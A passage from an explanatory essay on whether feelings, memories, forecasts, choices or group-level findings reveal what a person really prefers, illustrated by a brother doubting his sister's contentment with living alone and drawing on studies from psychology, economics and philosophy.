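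The evidence that peaks and endings matter is strong. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found a correlation of .58 (95 percent confidence interval .49 to .66) between the peak and end of an experience and people's later judgement of it. The length of the experience had almost no effect on that judgement.

But the average of all the moments predicted these judgements about as well as the peak and end did. This is possible because someone who has had a good month will usually also have had a good best day and a good last day. To see whether peaks and endings matter in their own right, researchers have to check whether adding them improves a prediction that already includes the average.

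Scharbert and colleagues compared people's happiness ratings in daily life with how happy they said they were overall. The average rating alone accounted for 45.7 percent of the variation in how happy people said they were in general, and adding the best and last ratings raised this to 48.1 percent. For happiness over the past four weeks, adding them raised the figure only from 34.2 to 34.9 percent. The effects were somewhat larger when the researchers used the best and last days or weeks instead of single ratings, but the results were inconsistent.

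The rule seems to work best for a short episode with a clear ending, such as a medical procedure. Two years of living alone include many emotional peaks and have not ended, so a bad evening just before the brother calls may affect his sister's answer a little but probably won't determine it.

### The spring break study

Feelings on holiday are more like those of ordinary life than the pain of holding a hand in cold water is. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (*What to Do on Spring Break?*, 2003) followed students before, during and after their spring holiday to find out which of their feelings best predicted whether they would want to repeat it. Forty-six students took part, and the researchers analysed data from 41.

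Two weeks before the break, and again a few days before it, the students predicted how they would feel. They rated five positive emotions, such as happy and calm, and five negative ones, such as irritated and worried, and said how much they expected to enjoy the trip. During the break, the computers beeped at seven random moments a day, prompting the students to answer the same questions about the present. The trips lasted eight days on average, so a typical student received more than 50 prompts.

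Students rated their enjoyment from memory a few days after the break and again about four weeks after it. About a week later, when they came in to collect their payment, they were asked whether, knowing what they now knew, they would take the same holiday again, answering on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes).

Students expected and remembered both more pleasure and more unpleasant feeling than they had recorded in the moment, by more than half a standard deviation in each case. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people forget how much of a holiday is spent on neutral things, such as waiting for a bus or looking for a cash machine.

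Students who had felt better during the trip were more likely to want to repeat it, but how fondly they remembered it was a stronger predictor. The researchers used *path analysis*, which estimates how strongly each measure is linked to the next when the others are held constant. Once memory was included, neither the students' predictions nor their momentary ratings added anything significant. For example, if two students remembered their trips equally fondly but one had recorded better moods at the time, those moods would not help predict which of them wanted to go again.

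Momentary feelings still mattered indirectly, because they strongly influenced what students remembered. Expectations also influenced memory, so a student who had looked forward to Florida tended to remember the trip as better than she had rated it at the time.

Remembered feelings predicted whether people wanted to repeat a trip better than momentary ratings did, even though memory was the less reliable measure. An average of dozens of momentary ratings contains less random error than a few answers on one questionnaire, so the momentary ratings should have predicted better if both had measured equally well whatever makes people want to repeat a trip.

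A person's memory of how an experience felt can therefore be wrong and still predict well what they want. Suppose the brother persuades his sister to carry a beeper for a month, and her ratings turn out lower than she remembers. Her memory may well be wrong, but if she is like these students, her wish to go on living alone will match it, so the low ratings would not show that she secretly wants to live with somebody. Whether she ought to want whatever felt best at the time is a separate question.

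With only 41 students, the study could easily have missed a modest direct effect of momentary feelings. The researchers also asked students what they would do, not what they had done, so the outcome was itself a self-report. Students gave both that answer and their memory ratings as overall judgements long after the trip. Someone who tends to be enthusiastic when summing things up would score high on both, which could make memory look like a better predictor than it is.

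Path analysis cannot settle what causes what. Remembering a trip fondly may make someone want to go again, but wanting to go again may also make her remember it fondly. The statistical model assumes the first direction without testing it against the second.

### Later tests

Stragà, Del Missier and colleagues (2017), in *Memory underpinnings of future intentions*, repeated the approach with a film. They showed 120 students the first 28 minutes of a Lebanese comedy. A week later, the students recalled scenes from it, judged it overall, and said how much they wanted to see the rest or a sequel. Their overall judgement strongly predicted how much they wanted to see more. Neither their enjoyment at the time nor how pleasant they found the recalled scenes had a significant effect beyond that judgement.

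In a second experiment, the researchers asked about films centred on particular characters, and the recalled scenes did matter. For a funny old woman with a small part, they mattered far more than the overall judgement of the film. People may rely on different memories for different questions. If the brother asks his sister whether she likes living alone, she will probably give her overall verdict, but if he asks whether she would like company for supper on Sundays, she is more likely to think about particular Sundays.

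*Remembered Experiences and Revisit Intentions* (Barnes, Mattsson and Sørensen, 2016) reports a survey of 55 visitors to a Danish safari park. Their memories six weeks after the visit predicted their wish to return better than their memories a day or two after it. This is weaker support because the researchers took no ratings during the visit and asked about the later memories and the wish to return in the same questionnaire.

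These studies measured intentions. The cold-water study came closer to measuring behaviour, since the students believed they would have to go through with whichever trial they picked. Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman measured behaviour directly in a 2003 trial with 682 patients having a colonoscopy. For a random half, the doctor left the instrument in place briefly at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant, and over the following years they were slightly more likely to come back for another one.

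Because the patients were assigned at random, their willingness to return cannot explain why those given the better ending remembered the procedure more favourably. The trial therefore supports the idea that a better ending changes behaviour, and the improved memory is the obvious explanation. But the effect was small, and people have colonoscopies for their health, so how the procedure felt was only one of their reasons for returning or staying away.

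### Mistaken forecasts

A person choosing between two ways of living has to predict how each would feel. Psychologists call this *affective forecasting*. Many studies have found that people overestimate how much events will affect their feelings, an error known as the *impact bias*. One cause is that people focus on the event and forget everything else that will be on their minds.

Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, give an example about cars. They asked students how strongly they would feel ten positive emotions while driving each of three cars. They asked some university staff how they usually felt when driving their own cars, and others how they had felt driving to work that day. Another group, recruited online, described the last time they had driven just for fun. The table shows average ratings from 0 to 6. The drivers' ratings are estimates for cars worth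 as much as the three models.

| What people rated | BMW | Honda Accord | Ford Escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' predictions | 4.53 | 3.10 | 1.91 |
| How drivers usually feel | 4.99 | 4.21 | 3.38 |
| Today's drive to work | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| Last drive just for fun | 4.83 | 4.46 | 3.97 |

Drivers of expensive cars said they usually enjoyed driving more, as the students predicted, but the value of the car made no significant difference to how much people said they had enjoyed driving to work that day. Schwarz and Xu argue that a car affects drivers' feelings only while they are paying attention to it, and people driving to work are thinking about traffic or their first meeting. The evidence isn't perfect, since even the reports about the drive to work came from memory and different people answered each question.

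The example also suggests why people don't learn from such errors. They predict how driving a BMW will feel from their general beliefs about BMWs, and later use the same beliefs to reconstruct how it usually felt, so the memory seems to confirm the prediction. Xu and Schwarz (2009), in *Do We Really Need a Reason to Indulge?*, found the same pattern with treats. People expected to feel worse about indulging without a good reason, and generally remembered feeling worse, but their reports of the most recent occasion showed no difference.

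The size of forecasting errors depends on what people are asked to predict. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that researchers often ask people to predict one thing and then measure another. In a typical study, they ask, "If your candidate loses, how will you feel in general?" People take this to mean how they will feel about the loss. After the election, the researchers ask how people feel in general without mentioning the election, so the answers are milder.

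To test this, the researchers asked 394 students with a preferred candidate to predict their happiness if Barack Obama won the 2008 election. Some predicted how they would feel in general and others how they would feel about the result. After the election, the researchers asked them one of the same two questions. Students accurately predicted their feelings about the result, but overestimated their general feelings when the later question didn't mention the election. In further experiments, most people misunderstood the general question, and making it clearer significantly reduced the error.

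Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author on the 1977 paper, criticised Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis, offered other explanations for the experiments, and concluded that the impact bias was real. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. A single average for the size of the bias would hide their disagreement. People seem fairly good at predicting how they will feel about something when they think of it, and worse at predicting how much it will affect an ordinary day. Even the second error is probably smaller than the older studies suggested, because part of it came from how those studies worded their questions.

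Most of this research also concerns rare and important events, such as elections and break-ups, as *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* points out. Living with somebody is mostly ordinary evenings, and people may predict their feelings about these better because they have had so many.

### When an adviser should speak up

The brother has good reason to speak up if his sister's preference depends on a forecast and he has evidence that the forecast is wrong. If she refuses to take a lodger because she expects to feel crowded every evening, he could tell her that the lodger he has in mind works nights, or that she said the same before a cousin stayed for six weeks and then hardly noticed him. If her real reason is that she wants the spare room for painting, correcting her forecast about evenings shouldn't change her mind.

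The error must also be large enough to change her ranking. Say she expects to feel 7 out of 10 living alone and 5 out of 10 with a lodger, and would choose only on that basis. If both forecasts are 2 points too high, she would still feel better living alone, by 5 to 3. If only the forecast for living alone is too high, by 3 points, she would feel better with the lodger, by 5 to 4. The brother can't tell which of these is true of her just from knowing that people generally exaggerate their future feelings.

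He is also forecasting, probably with less information. When he imagines his sister's evenings, he thinks about her being alone. She may spend those evenings thinking about a novel or a problem at work, much as a BMW owner drives to work without thinking about the car.

Schwarz and Xu recommend thinking about what one is leaving out and paying attention to other people's experience, but they add that attempts to correct people's focus in this way have rarely succeeded. A trial might work better. The woman could have a friend to stay for a month and write down how she feels on some ordinary evenings during the visit. If she waits until afterwards and the visit ends with an argument, she may remember the whole month as worse than it was.

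## Do feelings or choices show what someone prefers?

Suppose the woman who lives alone records her mood for a month, and nobody disputes it. She is lonely on most Sunday evenings and fairly cheerful the rest of the week. Her brother now knows how she feels, but not whether she would rather live with somebody, because he doesn't know how much those Sundays matter to her compared with everything else about her home.

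Jeremy Bentham thought, roughly, that people always prefer whatever feels best. He wrote that nature had placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". If he was right, feelings show what someone prefers. A preference is then a forecast of pleasure, and anyone who can forecast a person's pleasure better than that person can correct them.

Robert Nozick's best-known objection to hedonism, from 1974, is a thought experiment about a machine that gives people any experiences they like. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, even though life in the machine would feel better. A hedonist can reply that they are just wary of change. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine, about half wanted to stay, so wariness of change seems to explain part of the refusal. But the others wanted to leave, although he had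 not told them that life outside would feel any better.

### Preference as an overall ranking

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, rejects two common definitions of preference, one based on what people expect to benefit them and the other on what they choose. He defines a preference as a *total subjective comparative evaluation*, an overall ranking that counts moral commitments along with everything else. Wanting isn't comparative, since a person can want two things she can't have together without ranking them. The ranking is subjective because she ranks the options as she understands them, even if she has misunderstood them.

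Ranking options by enjoyment alone gives only a partial ranking of what someone prefers. It matches their total ranking if enjoyment is all that matters to them, but people also care about things that will never affect how they feel. In one of Hausman's examples, a voter wants a particular party to control the Senate although she is sure the result won't affect her own interests. Remembered enjoyment best predicted whether the students studied by Wirtz and colleagues wanted to repeat a holiday, but it is still only one reason for wanting something.

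A total ranking can still be careless or rest on a whim or a mistake. So the brother may think his sister's preference is foolish, but that doesn't show she really prefers something else.

Preferences also depend on details that a short question leaves out. Whether a man prefers one scoop of ice cream or two depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his suit. "Living with somebody" is at least as vague. The woman might rank living alone above sharing with a stranger, but below sharing with an old friend. If her brother asks whether she would like to live with somebody, she might say no because she is picturing a stranger.

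She may also have no settled ranking. Economists usually assume that people can rank any two options, but Hausman treats this as an idealisation that is true of nobody. *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) rejects his account and argues that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference. Whoever is right about economics, if the woman has never seriously compared living alone with living with her friend, she has no hidden preference between them, and her brother is wrong to say that she secretly prefers company.

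### Choosing the option that would make one less happy

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people would choose what they expected to make them happiest. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. Each question described two options, such as a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and one that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only about 6. Most people were asked both which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life, though some groups were asked only one or the other.

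On average, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier 83 percent of the time. When the two answers differed, they usually differed in the same direction. In Denver, 12 percent of people expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the better-paid job, and only 1 percent said the reverse. In all seven scenarios that offered more money in exchange for something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when judging their happiness.

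The table shows results for the students who answered both questions, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| First option or second option | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay | 23% | 1% |
| A career they love or a more practical one | 35% | 3% |
| A more sociable college or a more selective one | 22% | 3% |
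| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the fare | 12% | 5% |
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit question as a check, since hardly anything except enjoyment should matter when choosing fruit. They based the questions about careers, college and Thanksgiving on decisions that students had described as important in their own lives. Choosing where to live is probably more like choosing a career than choosing a piece of fruit.

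The students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness was still the best single predictor, accounting for 38 percent of the variation in choices. The other eleven together accounted for 21 percent, and all twelve for 41 percent. The most influential aspects after happiness were sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status. A one-point rise in expected happiness went with a rise of 0.46 points in how firmly someone would choose an option, compared with 0.12 for purpose and 0.08 for control.

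This partly supports the brother. If his sister told him that she expected to be happier living with somebody, that would be good evidence that she would choose to. But she hasn't said so, and her loneliness on Sundays doesn't imply that she expects it.

Someone who thinks preferences aim at happiness could call these choices mistakes. The psychologist Christopher Hsee has argued that people give too little weight to how things will feel and too much to things they can count, such as pay. Benjamin and colleagues don't take a position on which answer shows what people prefer. When they asked students whether any such differences in their answers were mistakes, only 7 percent said yes, though 23 percent thought they would regret them. If people still stand by a choice after noticing it may make them less happy, it's hard to see why their expected happiness should count as their real preference.

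The choices were hypothetical, and asking the same people both questions seems to have exaggerated the difference between the answers. Where the researchers could compare the two designs, the answers differed by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 when different people answered each.

However, a single question can miss people's willingness to give up happiness for something else. Some of the Denver patients chose between a lasting legacy and a higher income, with the income set at three different levels. Among those whose answers moved consistently towards the money as the amount rose, an average of 12 percent at each level chose one option but thought the other would make them happier, and 22 percent did so at least once across the three levels.

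### Wanting without liking

People can also feel drawn to things they don't enjoy. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues once assumed that wanting and liking always went together. In the 1980s, most researchers thought the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge measured rats' pleasure by their faces, since rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape at something bitter. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped eating and would have starved with food beside them. But when researchers put sugar in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as usual.

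Berridge concluded that dopamine mainly drives "wanting", by which he means the pull of a reward or a cue for it. He and Terry Robinson use this to explain why addicts crave a drug more without enjoying it more. Repeated use can make the dopamine system more sensitive, which increases "wanting". *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that if dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should then enjoy the drug more and might need less of it, but nobody thinks addiction works that way.

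*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Edmund Rolls's theory that the same reward is both what an animal works for and what produces an emotion when the animal gets it. On this theory, "wanting" and "liking" only appear to be separate, and experiments on "wanting" mostly concern a learned tendency to approach things associated with rewards.

Even if Berridge is right, "wanting" in his sense is not a preference. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes this "wanting" from ordinary wanting, which has a goal the person can state. The woman might feel a strong urge to ring a former boyfriend whenever she sees his name on her phone, know she wouldn't enjoy the call, and rank living with him below every other arrangement. If her brother saw her reach for the phone, he would learn about the urge but not how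 she ranks living with him.

In his 1971 account of desires about desires, Harry Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, and a willing addict, who is glad to have the desire. Frankfurt thinks people identify with the desire they want to act on, so the unwilling addict acts against his own will when he takes the drug. Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and that Frankfurt needs to explain why it should have special authority.

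Such conflicts seem to be common. Benjamin and colleagues asked people both what they thought they would choose and what they would *want* themselves to choose, and the answers differed in 28 percent of cases. The woman might long for company and wish she didn't, or live happily alone and wish she were more sociable. Her brother would need to know which of these wishes she stands by when she weighs everything up.

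### Choices as evidence

Economists have often tried to avoid these problems by looking at what people do. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers based on what they buy, which became known as *revealed preference*. If the woman rents a flat when she could have afforded a room in a shared house, she reveals that she prefers the flat. An economist can check whether her choices are consistent without asking her anything. They are inconsistent if she later takes the room when the same flat is still available and she can afford it.

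On the strictest version of this theory, preferences are choices. *Preferences as fairness judgments* compares this use of the word to a formula in physics that predicts how a leaf falls. This definition may be all a company needs to predict which fitness app people will buy. It would also imply that the brother is wrong about his sister, because she has had two years to look for a flatmate and hasn't.

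But a choice also depends on beliefs. In the philosopher Francesco Guala's example, Vincent goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony goes there too, but he prefers Pizza Vesuvio and wrongly thinks it is closed. Similarly, the woman may live alone only because she thinks her friend would never agree to share. Johanna Thoma, who defends a form of revealed preference, replies that economists should describe the options as the chooser sees them, in which case Tony never had a choice between the two restaurants. This solves the problem in theory, but the observer then has to find out what Tony believes, and the easiest way is to ask him.

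Amartya Sen's most influential objection is that people also act from commitment. In a story from "Rational Fools" (1977), two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first boy complains, saying he would have taken the small one. The second might ask why he is complaining, since he got the apple he says he would have picked. But the first boy would have picked the small apple out of politeness, and he would rather have eaten the large one.

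Hausman would count politeness as part of the first boy's total ranking, so he would say the boy preferred, all things considered, to take the small apple. He and Sen can agree about what happened, but they use "preference" differently, and the brother can easily shift from one use to the other. Suppose his sister lives alone so that their mother can stay whenever she is ill. She might enjoy having a flatmate more but still prefer, all things considered, to keep the room free. If her brother says she "really" wants a flatmate, he is ignoring a reason she takes seriously.

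Choices also show nothing about options people never had. A voter probably cares more about who wins than about how she votes, but she can choose only how she votes. If nobody the woman likes has ever offered to live with her, two years of living alone show only that she preferred it to the other arrangements available to her.

### When choices mislead

The economists John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian (2008) list five conditions under which choices are more likely to differ from a person's actual interests:

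- The person ends up with an option by doing nothing.
- The options are complicated.
- The person has little experience of them.
- Somebody is marketing one of them.
- The costs and benefits come at different times.

Several of these could apply to the woman. If she has lived alone since a divorce and never got round to moving, she lives alone partly by default. If she has never shared a flat as an adult, she has little experience of the alternative. She would also have to go to the trouble of interviewing flatmates now, before she had any of the company.

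Doing nothing is especially hard to interpret. Far more people are registered as organ donors in countries that register everyone who doesn't object. *Nudging to donate organs* discusses one explanation, that people take the default as a recommendation from experts. If so, they may have had no preference of their own and followed the advice, or they may prefer to do whatever the experts recommend, and being on the register doesn't show which.

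Findings like these have undermined economists' old consensus, described in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, that people's preferences are complete, consistent, unaffected by irrelevant details and revealed in their choices. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* says that choices "sometimes" promote people's welfare, and gives inertia, limited attention and unrealistic optimism as some reasons why they may not.

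*Be Happy* reports an objection to defining a person's true preference as whatever she would choose without these biases. The more biases researchers find, the objection goes, the harder it becomes to work out what she would choose. The brother has the same difficulty. He can say that his sister would choose company if she weren't so set in her ways, but knowing that she is set in her ways isn't evidence of what she would otherwise choose.

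A choice is better evidence of what someone prefers when they make it actively, more than once and with good alternatives. If the woman had enjoyed living with her friend for six months, turned down an offer to make it permanent and gone back to living alone, her brother would have little reason left to doubt that she prefers living alone.

### What people say they want in a partner

People might not know what they want in a romantic partner. Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner. They also rated how well each trait described their current partner or, if they were single, the person they most wanted to be with, and they reported their romantic feelings for that person. The researchers measured a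 trait's "revealed" importance by how closely its ratings tracked those feelings.

The stated ranking (what people said they wanted) and the revealed ranking (how closely each trait was linked to their romantic feelings) were broadly similar. Loyalty came first in the stated ranking and second in the revealed one, and being supportive came third in both. But people seemed to underrate physical attraction. "A good lover" was twelfth in the stated ranking but first in the revealed one, and "smells good" rose from fifteenth to fourth. "A good listener" fell from fifth to fourteenth.

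The results are most striking for heterosexual men and women. People rated how desirable each trait was on a scale from 1 to 11. A score of 0 for the link between a trait and romantic feelings means there was no association.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Stated importance of attractiveness | 8.73 | 8.35 |
| Link between attractiveness and romantic feelings | .46 | .45 |
| Stated importance of earning potential | 7.50 | 8.74 |
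| Link between earning potential and romantic feelings | .27 | .28 |

Women said that earning potential mattered a good deal more than men said it did, but it tracked the feelings of both about equally.

People may know what they want in a partner despite the study's results. Both sets of figures come from what people said, and nobody observed a choice. Being in love may also lead someone to see her partner as sexy and a good lover, rather than the other way around. And a trait can matter a great deal even if it doesn't predict how strongly someone feels about the people she already likes. If a woman never dates men with bad tempers, all her partners will be fairly calm, and differences in calmness will explain little about which of them she loved.

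Eastwick and colleagues also found that people felt slightly more strongly about partners who matched their own particular ideals. The effect was .19 after the researchers allowed for traits that nearly everybody wants. It fell to .11 when they also accounted for how well the partner matched the average person's ideals. Matching those average ideals had an effect of .34. For single traits, the average effect of matching a person's own ideals was .04, so knowing that a woman says she wants an adventurous partner more than most people do helps only a little in predicting whom she will fall for. People choosing between imaginary homes knew much better how much weight they gave to each feature, perhaps because they could see the features in a table.

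Still, stated ideals have some value as evidence. In a separate American sample, 189 people described their ideals while single and had a new partner about three and a half months later. The match between their earlier ideals and the new partner's traits had an effect of .24, and they could not have adjusted their ideals to suit a partner they didn't yet have. The study also concerns what kind of partner people want, not whether they want one, so it doesn't support telling someone who says she doesn't want a partner that she does.

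### What people engage with online

Social media companies use a version of revealed preference when they treat a click or a reply as a sign that someone wants more of the same. In 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked whether the algorithm gave people what they said they wanted.

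In February 2023 the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users in the United States: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, users liked the tweets the algorithm chose very slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the most recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the users' political opponents or allies. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets.

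Some people may well enjoy the anger and be too embarrassed to say so. But when the researchers picked the ten tweets that each user said they most wanted, the selection contained less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards their opponents. People who were just trying to sound respectable would presumably have rejected hostility towards either side. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and half of those came from the algorithm.

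Engagement is also weak evidence of a total ranking. Someone may reply to an insulting tweet because it made her furious, just as people slow down to look at a car crash without wanting more crashes. Spending longer on a site isn't quite a choice between two sites either. Twitter users could switch to the chronological feed, but many may never have thought of it, so not switching is another passive choice. A better test would have people try both feeds for a few weeks and then pick one to keep.

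If the brother notices that his sister spends hours reading about other people's weddings, he should be equally careful. She might be wistful, bored or planning a present, and she could tell him which.

### Preferences shaped by a lack of options

The brother could also accept that his sister is content and prefers living alone, but argue that she came to prefer it only because she had no good alternative. Philosophers call a preference formed this way an *adaptive preference*.

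Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster thinks that people change what they want in this way without noticing, and that this differs from deliberately learning to value the life one has. As a rough way to tell the two apart, he suggests that people who adapt without noticing tend to think less of what they can't have, while those who change on purpose tend to find more to value in what they can have.

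Sen worries that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. If governments judged their lives by how satisfied they were, the worst treated could look well off. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were an especially deprived group, yet only 2.5 percent of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 percent of widowers. These reports were about health rather than preferences, but they show that people with low expectations may complain less about hardship.

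Martha Nussbaum makes a similar argument in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, who spent years carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Women there did the heavy carrying for less pay than the men and had no chance of promotion, but Jayamma did not protest. Nussbaum concludes that a just society should guarantee everyone certain opportunities, such as education and control over property, whether or not they ask for them. People could still turn the opportunities down.

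In a pilot survey by Benjamin and colleagues, students compared a world in which women have gained political and economic freedoms with one in which they haven't. Most of those who chose the world they expected to be less happy in chose the one with the freedoms. So people themselves may not regard contentment as a good enough reason to go without a freedom.

This argument is dangerous because almost anyone could use it to dismiss what a poor or oppressed person says. Serene Khader (2011) argues that many preferences that look adaptive are sensible responses to bad options. A woman may stay with a husband who controls her money because leaving would mean losing her home and her children. She has adapted her plans, but she may still want her own money and say so if asked. Uma Narayan (2002) makes a similar point about women who veil in communities that would punish them for refusing. Such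 a woman may dislike some parts of veiling and value others, so an outsider who sees only submission will misunderstand her.

Elizabeth Barnes (2009) points out that many disabled people say they are content and would not want to be non-disabled. If non-disabled people dismiss this as adaptation just because they think disability must be bad, then nothing a disabled person says could change their minds.

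Khader still thinks outsiders can reasonably suspect that a person's preference is adaptive when it conflicts with her basic well-being, she formed it in bad conditions, and she would probably give it up in better ones. But the suspicion is a reason to talk to the person and improve her options, and she may have reasons that the outsiders missed.

### How to tell whether one person's preference is adaptive

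The brother can't combine this argument with his original one. He began by saying that his sister claims to be content but isn't. If she has adapted, she probably *is* content, and what she says about her feelings and her preference is true. A finding that people who live alone are secretly lonely would then count against his new argument, if it applied to her.

He would first need to know what she wanted before she lived alone. Adaptation is more likely if she had hoped to share a home, lost the chance, and only then began to say that flatmates are a nuisance, and much less likely if she had turned down good offers to share. The timing isn't conclusive, because she may have tried living alone out of necessity and discovered that she liked it. People often learn what they like from experience, and a preference learned this way isn't adaptive just because they had no alternative at first.

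What someone who lives alone says about having a flatmate also helps show whether she prefers living alone. If she has never had a flatmate but insists that they all steal food and play loud music, she may be running down something she can't have, like the fox who called the grapes sour without having tasted them. If she says that her friend would be good company but that she would miss having the place to herself, she is comparing the two quite fairly.

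The most informative test would be for her brother to help her find a flat that she and her friend could afford, with a lease that either could end after a month. If she moved in and was glad of it, he would have good evidence that a lack of options had held her back, but not necessarily that it had changed what she wanted, since she may have wanted this all along and thought it impossible. If she refused, her preference for living alone would look less like an adaptation to her lack of options, but a long-standing adaptation might survive one offer, particularly if she doubted that the opportunity would last.

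He should also apply the same tests to himself. People who live with a spouse have adapted to their circumstances too, and some might have preferred to live alone if they could have afforded it. If he would not question a married friend's contentment on this evidence, he has no better reason to question his sister's.

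## What does a finding about a group say about one member?

Suppose a careful study compares what people who live alone say with a measure everybody trusts, and finds that on average they overstate their contentment. That supports the brother, but he still has to show that the finding applies to his sister, who wasn't in the study.

In an invented example, people rate their contentment on a scale from 1 to 7, and on average their ratings are 0.5 points higher than what they feel. The standard deviation of these gaps, a measure of how widely they vary, is 1.5 points. If the gaps follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 37 percent of people have a gap of zero or less, because zero is a third of a standard deviation below the average (0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33). So although the group overstates its contentment on average, more than a third of its members report theirs accurately or understate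 it, and about 16 percent understate it by a full point or more.

With 400 participants, the researchers could be fairly sure that the average overstatement was between 0.35 and 0.65 points, and with 4,000 they could be surer, but 37 percent of people would still not overstate. Statistical significance is a measure of how sure the researchers are that the average isn't zero, not of how many people are like the average.

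The brother could subtract half a point from whatever score his sister gives. Doing this for everyone's score would bring 57 percent of the scores closer to the truth and push 43 percent further away. The typical error would fall by about 5 percent, from 1.58 points to 1.5. If she had marked 6, his corrected estimate would be 5.5, which would still mean she is fairly content.

The 37 percent depends on the shape of the distribution. If one person in ten overstated by five points and everybody else was exactly right, the average would still be 0.5 and the standard deviation 1.5, but 90 percent of people would not overstate. Some of the spread could come from errors in the comparison measure. If they made up half the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the share who don't overstate would fall from 37 to 32 percent. If the gaps were normally distributed with a standard deviation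 of 1.5, the average overstatement would have to be about 2.5 points for 95 percent of people to overstate.

### How much a correlation improves a guess

Many findings about groups are correlations. Suppose the number of evenings people spend alone correlates at .3 with how lonely they are. As with facial expressions and reported emotions, that accounts for only 9 percent of the variance. The error that remains when someone uses a correlation *r* to predict one person's score is:

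remaining error = √(1 − r²) × original error

For a correlation of .3, √(1 − 0.09) is about 0.95, so the error shrinks by only about 5 percent. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the brother guesses the average for everybody, his typical error is 10 points. If he takes each person's evenings alone into account, it is about 9.5. He would need a correlation of about .87 to reduce the error to 5 points.

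A correlation of .3 can still be useful to someone who makes many decisions. If both measures are normally distributed, a person who spends more evenings alone than average has a 60 percent chance of being lonelier than average. A council that sent visitors to 1,000 such people would reach about 600 who were lonelier than average, compared with 500 if it picked people at random. The council can do some good despite being wrong about the other 400, but the brother is judging only his sister, and he has a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her. His guess would be more reliable if she spent far more evenings alone than average. Someone two standard deviations above the average has a 74 percent chance of being lonelier than average.

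### Fast typists make fewer mistakes

A correlation across a group can also be the opposite of the correlation within each person in it. In *Ecological fallacy*, Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025) use typing as an example. People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice, but each person makes more mistakes when she speeds up. The first is a *between-person* relationship, which is about differences among people, and the second is a *within-person* relationship, which is about changes in one person over time.

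These invented figures have both features:

| Typist | Typing slowly | Typing fast |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 30 words a minute, 8% errors | 40 words a minute, 10% errors |
| Office worker | 60 words a minute, 4% errors | 70 words a minute, 6% errors |
| Professional | 90 words a minute, 1% errors | 100 words a minute, 3% errors |

Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*, where a trend in the combined data differs from the trend within each part, or even reverses it. Advising the beginner to type faster to make fewer mistakes would be an example of the *ecological fallacy*, the error of applying a statistical result about a group to the individuals in it.

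In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the American census to give the best-known demonstration that a pattern among groups can reverse among individuals. States with more immigrants had lower rates of illiteracy, with a correlation of about −.53. Yet immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country. The state pattern arose because immigrants had tended to settle where more of the locals could read.

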